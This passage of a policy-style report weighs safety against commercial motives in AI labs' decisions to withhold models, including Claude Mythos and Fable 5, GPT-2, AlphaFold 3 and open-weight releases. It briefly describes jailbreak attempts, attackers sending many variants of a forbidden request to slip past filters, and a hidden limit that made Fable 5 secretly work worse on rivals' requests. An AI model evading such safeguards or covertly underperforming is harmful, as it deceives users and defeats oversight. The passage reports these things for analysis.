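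OpenAI's release also affected how much harm Anthropic could prevent, because Commey describes the defenders' head start as ending once skilled attackers have a substitute. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. But GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos on the institute's tests by the end of April, so anyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards had a substitute about three weeks after the head start was announced. By 2 June the defenders had found more than 10,000 serious flaws but were far from finished, and Anthropic wrote that the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them.

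The partners still benefited, because they could search with a less restricted model while attackers had to work around filters that would slow most of them down. But refusing everyone else protected less and less, and a company that cared only about safety would have been right to reconsider.

### The release of Fable 5

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it would need highly robust safeguards before a general release, and that as far as it knew, neither it nor any other developer had yet built them. On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company was selling a public version less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

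Fable 5's safeguards are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that read requests and pass risky ones to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. They passed on requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the system, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing none found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round the protections on many kinds of request. The UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

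Work on that scale must have been well under way on 2 June, and customers such as the payments company Stripe had already tried the model. Anthropic's two statements are easier to reconcile if they set different standards. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were strong but also precise enough not to block legitimate work. The safeguards it released a week later were strong but imprecise. The company admitted that, to launch as soon as it safely could, it had accepted "overly broad" protections, including one that sent most biology questions to the weaker model.

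This explains how Anthropic could release Fable 5 in June, but not why it became willing to accept crude filters then. A blunt rule that refused every request related to hacking would have been easier to build in April than a precise one. GPT-5.5 had reduced the benefit of waiting. Anthropic had also filed for its IPO on 1 June, and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* linked the launch to a potentially record-breaking share sale. The lower price and the rented chips may have mattered as well. These changes came within a few weeks, and each would have made a release more attractive, so the launch date is weak evidence of which one Anthropic had been waiting for.

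On Friday 12 June, the US government used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. In *AI #173*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, Mowshowitz reported the official explanation that Amazon, an Anthropic partner, had told the government that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials complained that when they phoned Amodei, he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. Mowshowitz doubted that the method counted as a jailbreak. Anthropic sent staff to Washington, and the models were available again after 19 days.

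Critics could say that Anthropic, which had refused to sell Mythos in April, was now arguing with a government that wanted the model off the market. They would have a point, because the withdrawal was expensive. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, written while the models were unavailable, warned that the order could damage Anthropic's IPO if the company could not sell its best models abroad. But one would also expect Amodei to resist the order if he believed that the filters worked and the reported weakness was minor. The government did not publish enough for outsiders to decide between these explanations, and the order is better evidence about the safeguards than about the motives behind the April decision. If filters that Anthropic had tested for weeks could still worry the government in June, a hurried set in April would probably have been worse.

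### The cost to Anthropic

In October 2026, Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them was holding Mythos back from February to June. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

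A rough calculation shows how much profit Anthropic might have been willing to give up to prevent harm to others. The company expected revenue of about $120 million a day between April and June. If a general release on 7 April had raised this by 5% for the nine weeks until Fable 5, the lost revenue would be about $380 million. Anthropic has put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, so if a public Mythos had raised that by 1% for nine weeks, the harm would have been about $870 million. Treating the lost revenue as the net gain from release, Anthropic would have withheld the model only if it was willing to give up about 44 cents of profit to prevent a dollar of harm. If its chips were already fully used and release would have gained it only $60 million, seven cents would have been enough.

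The 5% and the 1% are invented, and changing either one changes the answer a lot. The value of the lost lead is harder to estimate, because a company that leads can attract customers who stay for years. But only the weeks after 7 April count towards the cost of withholding the model. Amodei also counts February to April, which was ordinary preparation for a launch. Companies test a model before they sell it whether or not they are worried about criminals, and Anthropic's staff were using this one in the meantime.

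Anthropic may also have earned some of the money back through publicity. A few days after the announcement, Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the refusal was unusual for a company preparing to sell shares but could pay off in the long run. Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion at the time, and a new funding round had valued it at $965 billion by June. Mythos probably contributed to that increase, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue also more than doubled, which would have attracted investors anyway.

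### The sceptics and the defenders

Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, thought the alarm over Mythos was exaggerated. The best case for their side is that withholding the model helped Anthropic commercially, even if the model was dangerous. Anthropic had a private model, impressive numbers that few people could check, and an IPO on the way. Announcing that the model was too powerful to sell drew far more attention than putting it on sale would have. The largest companies in the world joined the programme, and Anthropic's sales staff could use each of them as a reference. In an article that Low (2026) reposted in June, one commenter said that "nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding", while accepting that Anthropic had been right to take the model seriously.

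Other commentators defended the restriction. The programmer and writer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, on the day of the announcement, that it sounded necessary to him. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasted the case with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, when the company had only a general worry about what a new kind of text generator might do, whereas Mythos could already produce working attacks. He argued that giving it to anybody with a credit card would have let attackers exploit almost all the world's software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described alarm among people who defend networks for a living and did not stand to gain from a share sale.

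Anthropic's defenders are more convincing about the danger, because the UK institute that ran tests had no product to promote, and Epoch's doubts were more about finding flaws than exploiting them. On presentation, the sceptics have the stronger case, since Anthropic could have briefed the organisations that needed to repair their software without a public launch, as people who find security flaws commonly do. It had reasons to go public, as millions of organisations outside the programme also had to prepare and the March leak had already revealed the model. But a quiet warning would have helped organisations protect themselves nearly as well, while doing much less for Anthropic's reputation.

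Anthropic's later behaviour only partly fits the marketing theory. If the company had held back the model mainly to impress investors, it might have been expected to boast of its restraint when it sought money from the public. Its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), appeared on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is modest evidence, because lawyers write prospectuses cautiously and the investors of the previous spring were a different audience, but it suggests that Anthropic's advisers did not regard expensive restraint as a selling point.

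### Restricted and general versions

After Altman's criticism, OpenAI made a limited release of its own. It gave GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, only to chosen defenders. Altman's critics found this funny, and it does weaken his complaint, since OpenAI had evidently concluded that some hacking abilities were too dangerous to sell to everyone. But it doesn't show that Anthropic acted only for safety. OpenAI lost little by restricting a specialised version when the general one was already on sale, and it could also benefit from the publicity. It never withheld the general model, which is the part of Anthropic's decision that would have cost money.

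By June, Anthropic had adopted nearly the same arrangement. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners. A chip shortage cannot explain the restricted access, because both versions need about the same computing power to answer a request. A wish to reserve the best technology for favoured customers cannot explain it either, since the public could buy nearly all of that technology. The restriction covers little besides hacking and biology, the abilities Anthropic had called dangerous.

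The restriction has also lasted. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, and those who qualify have fewer requests blocked. If Anthropic had used hackers as an excuse for a shortage, it would have had no reason to build this system after the shortage eased.

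This evidence concerns models that came after Mythos Preview, but it is the best available guide to the original decision. If Mythos Preview had been harmless, Anthropic would probably have sold it in April at a high price and in limited quantities, much as it sold Fable 5 in June while capacity was still tight. Even with all the chips it wanted, Anthropic would probably still have refused a general release in April, because it had no filter for hacking requests on its best public model. The decision therefore seems to have depended on the safety reason but not on the chip shortage. That is less certain for the later weeks of the restriction, when a rival had released a similar model and crude filters might already have been good enough. The most useful figure for testing this conclusion would be the cost of running Mythos Preview in April, which Anthropic has not published.

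## What do other held-back models show?

Outsiders have had more evidence about some other withheld models than about Mythos Preview. OpenAI spent nine months in 2019 looking for the misuse it had warned about, and in 2024 Google DeepMind published its own conclusions about the dangers of a model whose code it was withholding.

### GPT-2 and the search for misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four versions, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), but at first released only the smallest. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes the company's reason, "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". These concerns included fake news, impersonation by email and automated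 abuse on social media. OpenAI released the three larger versions in order of size, in May, August and November.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that, in the meantime, OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no clear sharing of malicious code and very few explicit plans. The people involved understood little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Staff thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have created some of the interest in misuse. They admitted that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

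Outside researchers showed that GPT-2 could be misused. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist, and it produced propaganda for each. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The second-largest version scored 6.72 out of 10 and the largest 6.91, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but thought that rate was too low to rely on the detector alone.

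By then the delay offered less and less protection. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, and a student in Munich had reproduced GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI conceded that determined people could reproduce the model even if it withheld the weights. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

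GPT-2 was not a product, so OpenAI would have earned nothing directly by publishing it and had no serving costs to avoid. Withholding it therefore tells us very little about how much profit the company would have sacrificed for safety. The publicity may have been worth something. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a non-profit, set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Still, OpenAI gave the larger models early to four research institutions under non-commercial agreements. It also published findings that made its own warning look exaggerated, which a company that only wanted a frightening reputation would have had little reason to do. Although it enjoyed the attention, OpenAI was probably sincere and too cautious.

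### AlphaFold 3 and Google's drug company

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including the small molecules that make up most drugs. In the developers' tests, it was accurate for 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52% for the best earlier software (Kahn, 2024, *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*).

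Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but withheld its code and weights. Scientists could use the model for non-commercial work through a free website, at first limited to ten predictions a day. They had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test new drug candidates on it. Isomorphic, which develops drugs and had partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis, used the model without these limits.

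The safety reason came mainly from the journal. *Nature* normally expects its authors to share code. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal weighs many factors in such decisions, "including the potential implications for biosecurity", meaning protection against dangerous diseases and biological weapons (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). Google DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts on biosecurity. However, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), published on the day of the launch, reported that the company thought the model could be "safely released" and added no material risk beyond that of similar tools.

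That conclusion accompanied a website, so it does not strictly cover publishing the weights, but much of the reasoning would apply to them too. AlphaFold 3 cannot design new proteins, and a public database already contained structures of proteins from viruses and other pathogens. Google DeepMind had also restricted a biological model before. In 2023 it published the code of AlphaMissense, a model for studying genetic diseases, but withheld other parts to prevent unsafe uses.

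Google DeepMind openly gave a commercial reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, quotes Pushmeet Kohli, the company's vice-president of research, who told a *Nature* reporter that it wanted to help scientists while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, found no statement in which the company named biosecurity as the reason for limiting access. The restrictions fit Kohli's account, since they excluded commercial users and new drug-like molecules, which matter most to a drug company's rivals. The website's biosecurity measure was a narrow trial of screening users' requests.

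Protest at least loosened the restriction. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it, and he joined other scientists in an open letter that drew more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May, according to GEN, a biotechnology news publication. While scientists were still signing, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and they did so on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that users still had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for the weights, and could not use them commercially. The form might serve biosecurity or commerce, but the ban on commercial use mainly protects Isomorphic.

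Meanwhile, other scientists were rebuilding the model. Google DeepMind had published a step-by-step outline of its method, which the protesters thought would take months to turn into working code. In September 2024 the start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1. A group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University had begun its own reconstruction, OpenFold3, and Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five drug companies worked together to train it on their private data. The restriction thus gave Isomorphic a head start of months, perhaps somewhat more.

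Isomorphic Labs has been more restrictive with the successor it announced in 2026, which by its own account more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reported that the company was keeping the new model entirely to itself. AlphaFold 3 was withheld for commercial reasons, and other people supplied the safety reason, so it would be unfair to call biosecurity the company's pretext.

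### Deep research and the missing API

OpenAI's deep research is an agent that searches the web for many minutes and writes a long report with references. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025, but not in the API. Three weeks later, subscribers paying $20 a month received 10 queries a month, and those paying $200 received 120 (Willison, 2025). Customers who used their full allowance therefore paid $2 or about $1.67 a query, respectively. The small allowances suggest that each query was expensive to run.

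Citing the system card for OpenAI's deep research model, TechCrunch reported in late February that OpenAI would not offer the model in its API while it reconsidered how to measure the risk of AI persuading people to change their beliefs. OpenAI then corrected the card, explaining that its persuasion work was separate from its release plans. The persuasion section of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) no longer mentions the API.

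Even the original explanation would have fitted the evidence poorly. OpenAI rated deep research's persuasion risk as medium, and its safety framework at the time allowed it to deploy any model rated medium or below. In one test, a model had to trick another into saying a secret word without arousing suspicion. Deep research succeeded 24% of the time, while o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model already available to developers, succeeded 62% of the time. OpenAI also judged deep research too slow and expensive for mass persuasion, and thought propagandists would choose something cheaper.

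Still, there is a case for the restriction. OpenAI said the model was unsuitable for mass persuasion partly because of its low usage limits, which applied to ChatGPT. A programmer with API access can send thousands of requests automatically, but OpenAI could have set low limits in the API too.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its safety framework tracks. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought the company might now handle persuasion through its rules on how customers use its models. Two months later OpenAI released deep research in its API, where The Decoder noted that developers could use versions based on two different models. The release came after the policy change, but also after several months in which OpenAI could have made the model cheaper or found more chips. If OpenAI's correction was accurate, the persuasion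 work did not affect the release date. The case is mostly a warning that a sentence in a system card can look like a company's considered reason and turn out to be a mistake, or an embarrassment.

### Tests before publishing the weights

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, which makes a delay for safety testing easier to justify. OpenAI used this argument in 2025 while preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June Sam Altman postponed the model, writing that the research team had done something unexpected and impressive that was worth waiting for. On 11 July he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas.

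On the day of the second delay, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong model with public weights. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to improve its own model before people compared the two. But Altman had readily given a reason unrelated to safety a month earlier, so he was under no obvious pressure to invent a safety reason in July.

OpenAI published the model in two sizes, under the name gpt-oss, on 5 August, along with tests that addressed the reason for the delay. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as an attacker with access to the weights, training the larger version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, then testing it. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. It might have slightly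 increased the biology capabilities available from open models.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a team that expects to release a model in August has reason to hope for reassuring results. But it described the method in enough detail for others to criticise, and anyone with enough computing power can use the published weights to repeat much of the work. Outsiders are better equipped to check the stated reason for this delay than for any other in the group, though they still can't tell whether the model also improved in other ways during those 25 days.

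Moonshot tried a different approach in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, giving up some of the model's ability instead of refusing customers. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. It published the weights twelve days after the launch.

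Removing the material gave little protection. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's view that hacking skill comes largely from general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material, much as OpenAI's researchers did with their own model. Moonshot gained users by publishing the model, which by early December led the open-weight models on one index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Removing the material may have lost Moonshot some customers who do security work, and did little for its publicity. The removal is therefore modest evidence that the company cared about misuse, but much weaker evidence that the model was safe to publish.

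### Meta, Alibaba and the business of closing

Meta was for several years the best-known American publisher of model weights. In July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were good for Meta, and safer because many people could inspect them. He also noted that Meta's business was not selling access to models. A year later, in a letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that such systems would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In 2026 Meta launched its most capable models, the Muse series, without public weights.

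Zuckerberg's second letter did not identify a dangerous ability, a threshold or a test result, so outsiders had nothing specific to check. Safety may still have weighed with Meta, since more capable models are more dangerous to publish and Zuckerberg had long reserved the right to stop publishing them. But the change came just as Meta gained stronger commercial reasons to withhold its models. It planned to spend up to $145 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and it had begun charging other companies to use its models, so free copies of its best work would now compete with its own sales.

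Some developers withhold a model's weights without mentioning safety. In mid-November 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it claimed could rival the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept the weights private. It had done the same with earlier Max models while publishing many smaller Qwen models. The smaller models attract developers and the largest earns money through Alibaba's cloud service, so commercial motives can explain the choice without any safety concern.

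Google DeepMind has applied similar thinking to its research papers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former staff, reported that the company had made publication harder and imposed a six-month wait on generative AI papers it considered strategic, to keep rivals from benefiting. One employee also said managers had blocked a paper because it showed Google's Gemini model in a poor light next to GPT-4. Blocking it protected the company's reputation but withheld information from people who wanted to know how safe Gemini was. People who leave over such rules may describe them harshly, but the commercial explanation seems likely.

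When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications." When asked about the decision, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but that he expected this to change. Companies seldom rank their motives in public, and the report alone did not show that competition mattered more.

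Sutskever's answer, Kohli's remark about Isomorphic and Altman's first postponement also count a little against the most cynical view of safety explanations. AI companies can admit to business reasons and carry on much as before, so they do not always need a pretext. Reactions to such admissions vary, though. Google DeepMind faced a protest over AlphaFold 3, and a company that called its model dangerous might have faced less criticism.

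### The ten cases side by side

The table applies the seven tests of motive to all the cases except GPT-4, where OpenAI withheld only a description. S means the evidence favours a safety motive, C means it favours a commercial one, and a dash means it is missing or could fit either.

| Case | Earlier rule | Internal records | Match to danger | Cheaper safeguards | Rivals' conduct | Timing of release | Visible cost |
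|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | – | S | – | – | S | – |
| AlphaFold 3 | – | C | C | C | – | C | – |
| Deep research in the API | C | – | C | C | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | S | – | S | S | – | S | – |
| Meta's closed models | – | – | C | – | C | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | S | S | – | – | S |
| Qwen4-Max | – | – | C | – | C | – | – |
| Google DeepMind's papers | – | C | C | – | – | C | – |
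| Voice Engine | – | – | S | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | S | – | C | – | – |

Several of these marks are debatable. AlphaFold 3's C for internal records is based on a risk assessment that the company finished before the launch and published itself, and another reader might want meeting minutes. The marks also differ in weight, so adding them up would be misleading. Mythos Preview has one S and one C, but the S reflects an arrangement that Anthropic kept through several later models, while the C is based on the behavior of a rival that may just have been less careful.

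The only test that gives a result for every case is whether the restriction matched the claimed danger or, for Alibaba and the papers, any danger at all. Outsiders can apply it because a company has to tell customers what is restricted, but a company that wanted a convincing pretext could design its restrictions to match the danger it claims. Internal records and visible costs are harder to fake, though the table has almost no entries for either.

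When the evidence points to a safety motive, the restriction tends to target a specific ability, such as copying a voice or breaking into a network, and to cover little else. When it points to a commercial motive, someone usually had a business that depended on exclusive access to the model. OpenAI seems to have meant its warning about GPT-2 but found almost no evidence of harm, so a sincere warning does not always mean the danger is real. With AlphaFold 3, the safety concern was real but had little to do with the decision to withhold the model.

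None of the ten cases looks as much like a pretext as Reckitt's withdrawal of its Suboxone tablets. That may be because AI companies are more honest, or because evidence of a pretext hasn't come out. Investigators with legal powers spent years on Reckitt's documents, and nobody has done the same for any of these models.

The table also doesn't show that about half of all withheld models are held back for safety, because it includes only cases that a company announced, a reporter uncovered or scientists complained about. Suppose developers withheld 100 models, 20 for safety and 80 for business reasons. They might announce 10 of the safety cases, because caution is good publicity, while only 5 of the business cases became known. An outsider would then count 10 safety cases out of 15, or 67%, when the true share was 20%. If journalists mostly pursued companies they suspected of hiding something,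 the known cases could instead understate the share held back for safety.

The sample is also narrower than its ten cases suggest, because four come from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and one company's habits can shape several cases. This report includes some cases because they contrast with one another. Calculating a rate would require a list of every model that developers finished but did not release, and only the developers could compile one.

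## What happens when safety and profit both favour restriction?

Outsiders may never learn whether a developer restricted a model such as Voice Engine for safety or for profit. The restriction can protect people either way, and a developer with both motives may stay careful longer than one motivated only by safety. Such a developer may also restrict a model more than the danger requires, because the extra caution doesn't reduce its profits.

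### The case for caution that pays

Ten hypothetical developers have equally dangerous models and differ only in *w*, the profit each would give up to prevent a dollar of harm to others. Their values of *w* run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Each believes that withholding its model would prevent $500 million of harm. If each would earn $200 million from a release, the five with a *w* above 0.4 withhold and the other five release. Criminals can then buy from the five that release, so the five that withhold prevent much less harm than they had hoped, and some of them will probably release too.

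If each developer would instead lose $50 million from a release, all ten withhold, including the one that doesn't care about strangers. Outsiders learn nothing about the developers' motives from this, but the public is much better protected. The developers are also likely to keep withholding under a new chief executive or pressure from impatient investors.

Safety measures can be profitable when customers value them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that monitoring for misuse protects the company's business customers, because criminals steal their login details and work from their accounts. Anthropic designed a new monitoring system with more than 100 customers, one of whom said the safeguards let his firm use AI in sensitive work that had been off limits. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar argument,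 crediting customers' feedback with helping the company build stronger safeguards. Both documents are partly advertising, but a bank that answers to regulators does have good reason to pay for a supplier that detects intruders.

Caution may also attract staff. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the business analyst Ben Thompson credits Anthropic with "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". He thinks OpenAI lost its lead partly because it was divided over what kind of company it was, and many talented people left for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* similarly concluded that the caution and stubbornness that had isolated Anthropic also helped establish its lead.

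These arguments apply only to the kinds of caution that pay. Profit can also favour restrictions that have little to do with danger.

### Fable 5's limits on rivals

Suppose Tarn, the invented company whose model finds flaws in software, has a *w* of 0.5. Blocking requests to attack hospital networks would prevent $40 million of harm and cost $5 million in sales, so Tarn blocks them. Blocking every request about security software would prevent another $2 million of harm and cost another $5 million, so Tarn allows those. Refusing to help rivals build their own models might prevent $2 million of harm, and it would earn Tarn $8 million by slowing them down. Tarn refuses, and could truthfully say that a careless rival might cause harm, even though it would also refuse rivals that posed no danger.

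Anthropic placed a restriction of this kind on Claude Fable 5. The original system card, which Stratechery quotes, described limits on requests for help developing the most advanced ("frontier") language models, including work such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. These limits were hidden from customers, unlike the filters for hacking and biology. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective on these requests, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

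Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", although it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would also stop those who ignored the terms.

Users reacted angrily, and two days after the launch Anthropic revised the card and made the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to the weaker Opus model, with a notice to the user. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and explained that it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible limit until they learn what triggers it, so a visible limit has to cover more requests, including more harmless ones. Hiding a limit does have that advantage, but Mowshowitz argued that it was far too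 small, because the damage is greater if many organisations suspect that a model is secretly working badly for them than if ten times as many are openly refused.

The safety reason has some weight, but findings in the same card weaken it. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its own researchers and had not doubled the pace of its AI progress, so a rival could expect only a modest boost from it. A modest boost might still matter if the rival was reckless, and Anthropic said the limits were aimed mainly at foreign adversaries, who can easily get round a ban on individual accounts. But one heading in the revised card refers to the limits as "competitive use safeguards", which suggests that at least some staff thought of them in commercial terms.

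Mowshowitz regards not wanting to help competitors as a legitimate motive, and he is right that few companies would sell a rival the means to overtake them. He objected to how insistently Anthropic presented the limits as a safety measure. Safety and commercial motives also mix in another of Fable 5's restrictions, which covers using Claude's answers to distil a competing model. Anthropic warned that distillation could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards, but distillation would also spread the company's most valuable product.

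### Thirty days of customers' data

Anthropic had promised some business customers "zero data retention", meaning that it would not keep their requests or the model's answers. From 9 June 2026, customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30-day storage of their requests and the answers, even if they bought the model through a cloud company.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) justifies this rule on the ground that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one method, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. A filter that checks each request and keeps no record of it cannot detect the pattern. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety work, not to train new models, and to log every time an employee read any of it.

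Thompson suspected that Anthropic would eventually train on the data anyway if the rule didn't drive away many customers. The company had kept the data within its reach rather than, for example, storing it with a third party. Records of real work are among the best materials for improving a model, and he thinks they are a major reason why AI companies sell subscriptions so cheaply. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of Claude.

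Customers objected to the rule from the start. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, predicted to investors that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Automated systems would look for patterns across many requests while the content stayed in storage the customer controlled, or was encrypted with keys only the customer held. OpenAI's staff would learn the type of risk found but not see the content.

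In September Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the data themselves, automated systems scan it, and the customers' own staff review anything suspicious. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* noted that the reversal came less than three months after the retention rule took effect. Anthropic denied that it had ever wanted the data for training. The new system supports that denial, since it gives up the access training would have required, and Anthropic does not charge for it.

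The reversal also suggests that the original rule was broader than the danger required, although the better design was not ready in June. OpenAI was still testing its version with early customers in August. It is harder to explain on safety grounds why Anthropic let eligible customers go back to zero data retention immediately, before its replacement was ready. For those customers, it was willing to do without the monitoring it had called necessary. It may have trusted them, but it had cited stolen login details as one of the dangers, and even a trusted customer such as a bank can have its login details stolen.

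Revenue is probably part of the explanation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses. In October, Anthropic still applied the 30-day rule to organisations with zero-retention agreements if it had not notified them that they were eligible.

Commercial pressure thus led Anthropic to stop hiding one restriction and to lift another for many of its most valuable customers. The limit on rivals remained. It affects few organisations, and Anthropic does not want to keep them as customers, so their complaints put little pressure on it. Markets are therefore a poor check on safety rules that hurt competitors, though a reasonable one on rules that annoy good customers.

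### Who checks the evidence

A developer that wants to sell a dangerous model has an incentive to play down the danger, and outside testers look for what it missed. If the developer gains from restricting the model, it may prefer to exaggerate the danger, and it also decides who can test the model. This makes it difficult to settle Heidy Khlaaf's objection that the published evidence could not support Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview.

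Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card itself. One of these gave the company its strongest single sign that the model could help people make new biological weapons, the danger it cited to justify its broad filter on biology questions. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without plant disease specialists beat all three teams with them, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

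This is alarming if it is right. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise cannot show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The time saved is also an estimate. Other scientists could repeat the exercise with a comparison group, but only if Anthropic gave them the unrestricted model.

Testers had trouble even with the public version. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing firm Vals AI put to it. On one set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93% and ranked second when the weaker model answered the questions it refused, but scored 56% and ranked 94th when Vals counted refusals as failures. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because the 30-day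 rule would have left its secret questions in storage outside its control.

Anthropic can reply that it shared some of the evidence. It gave access to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and to the UK AI Security Institute, and it published their findings. Both would damage their reputations by repeating a developer's exaggerations. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on methods or settings that outsiders could not use, but that this was common among leading developers. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how it compared models and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

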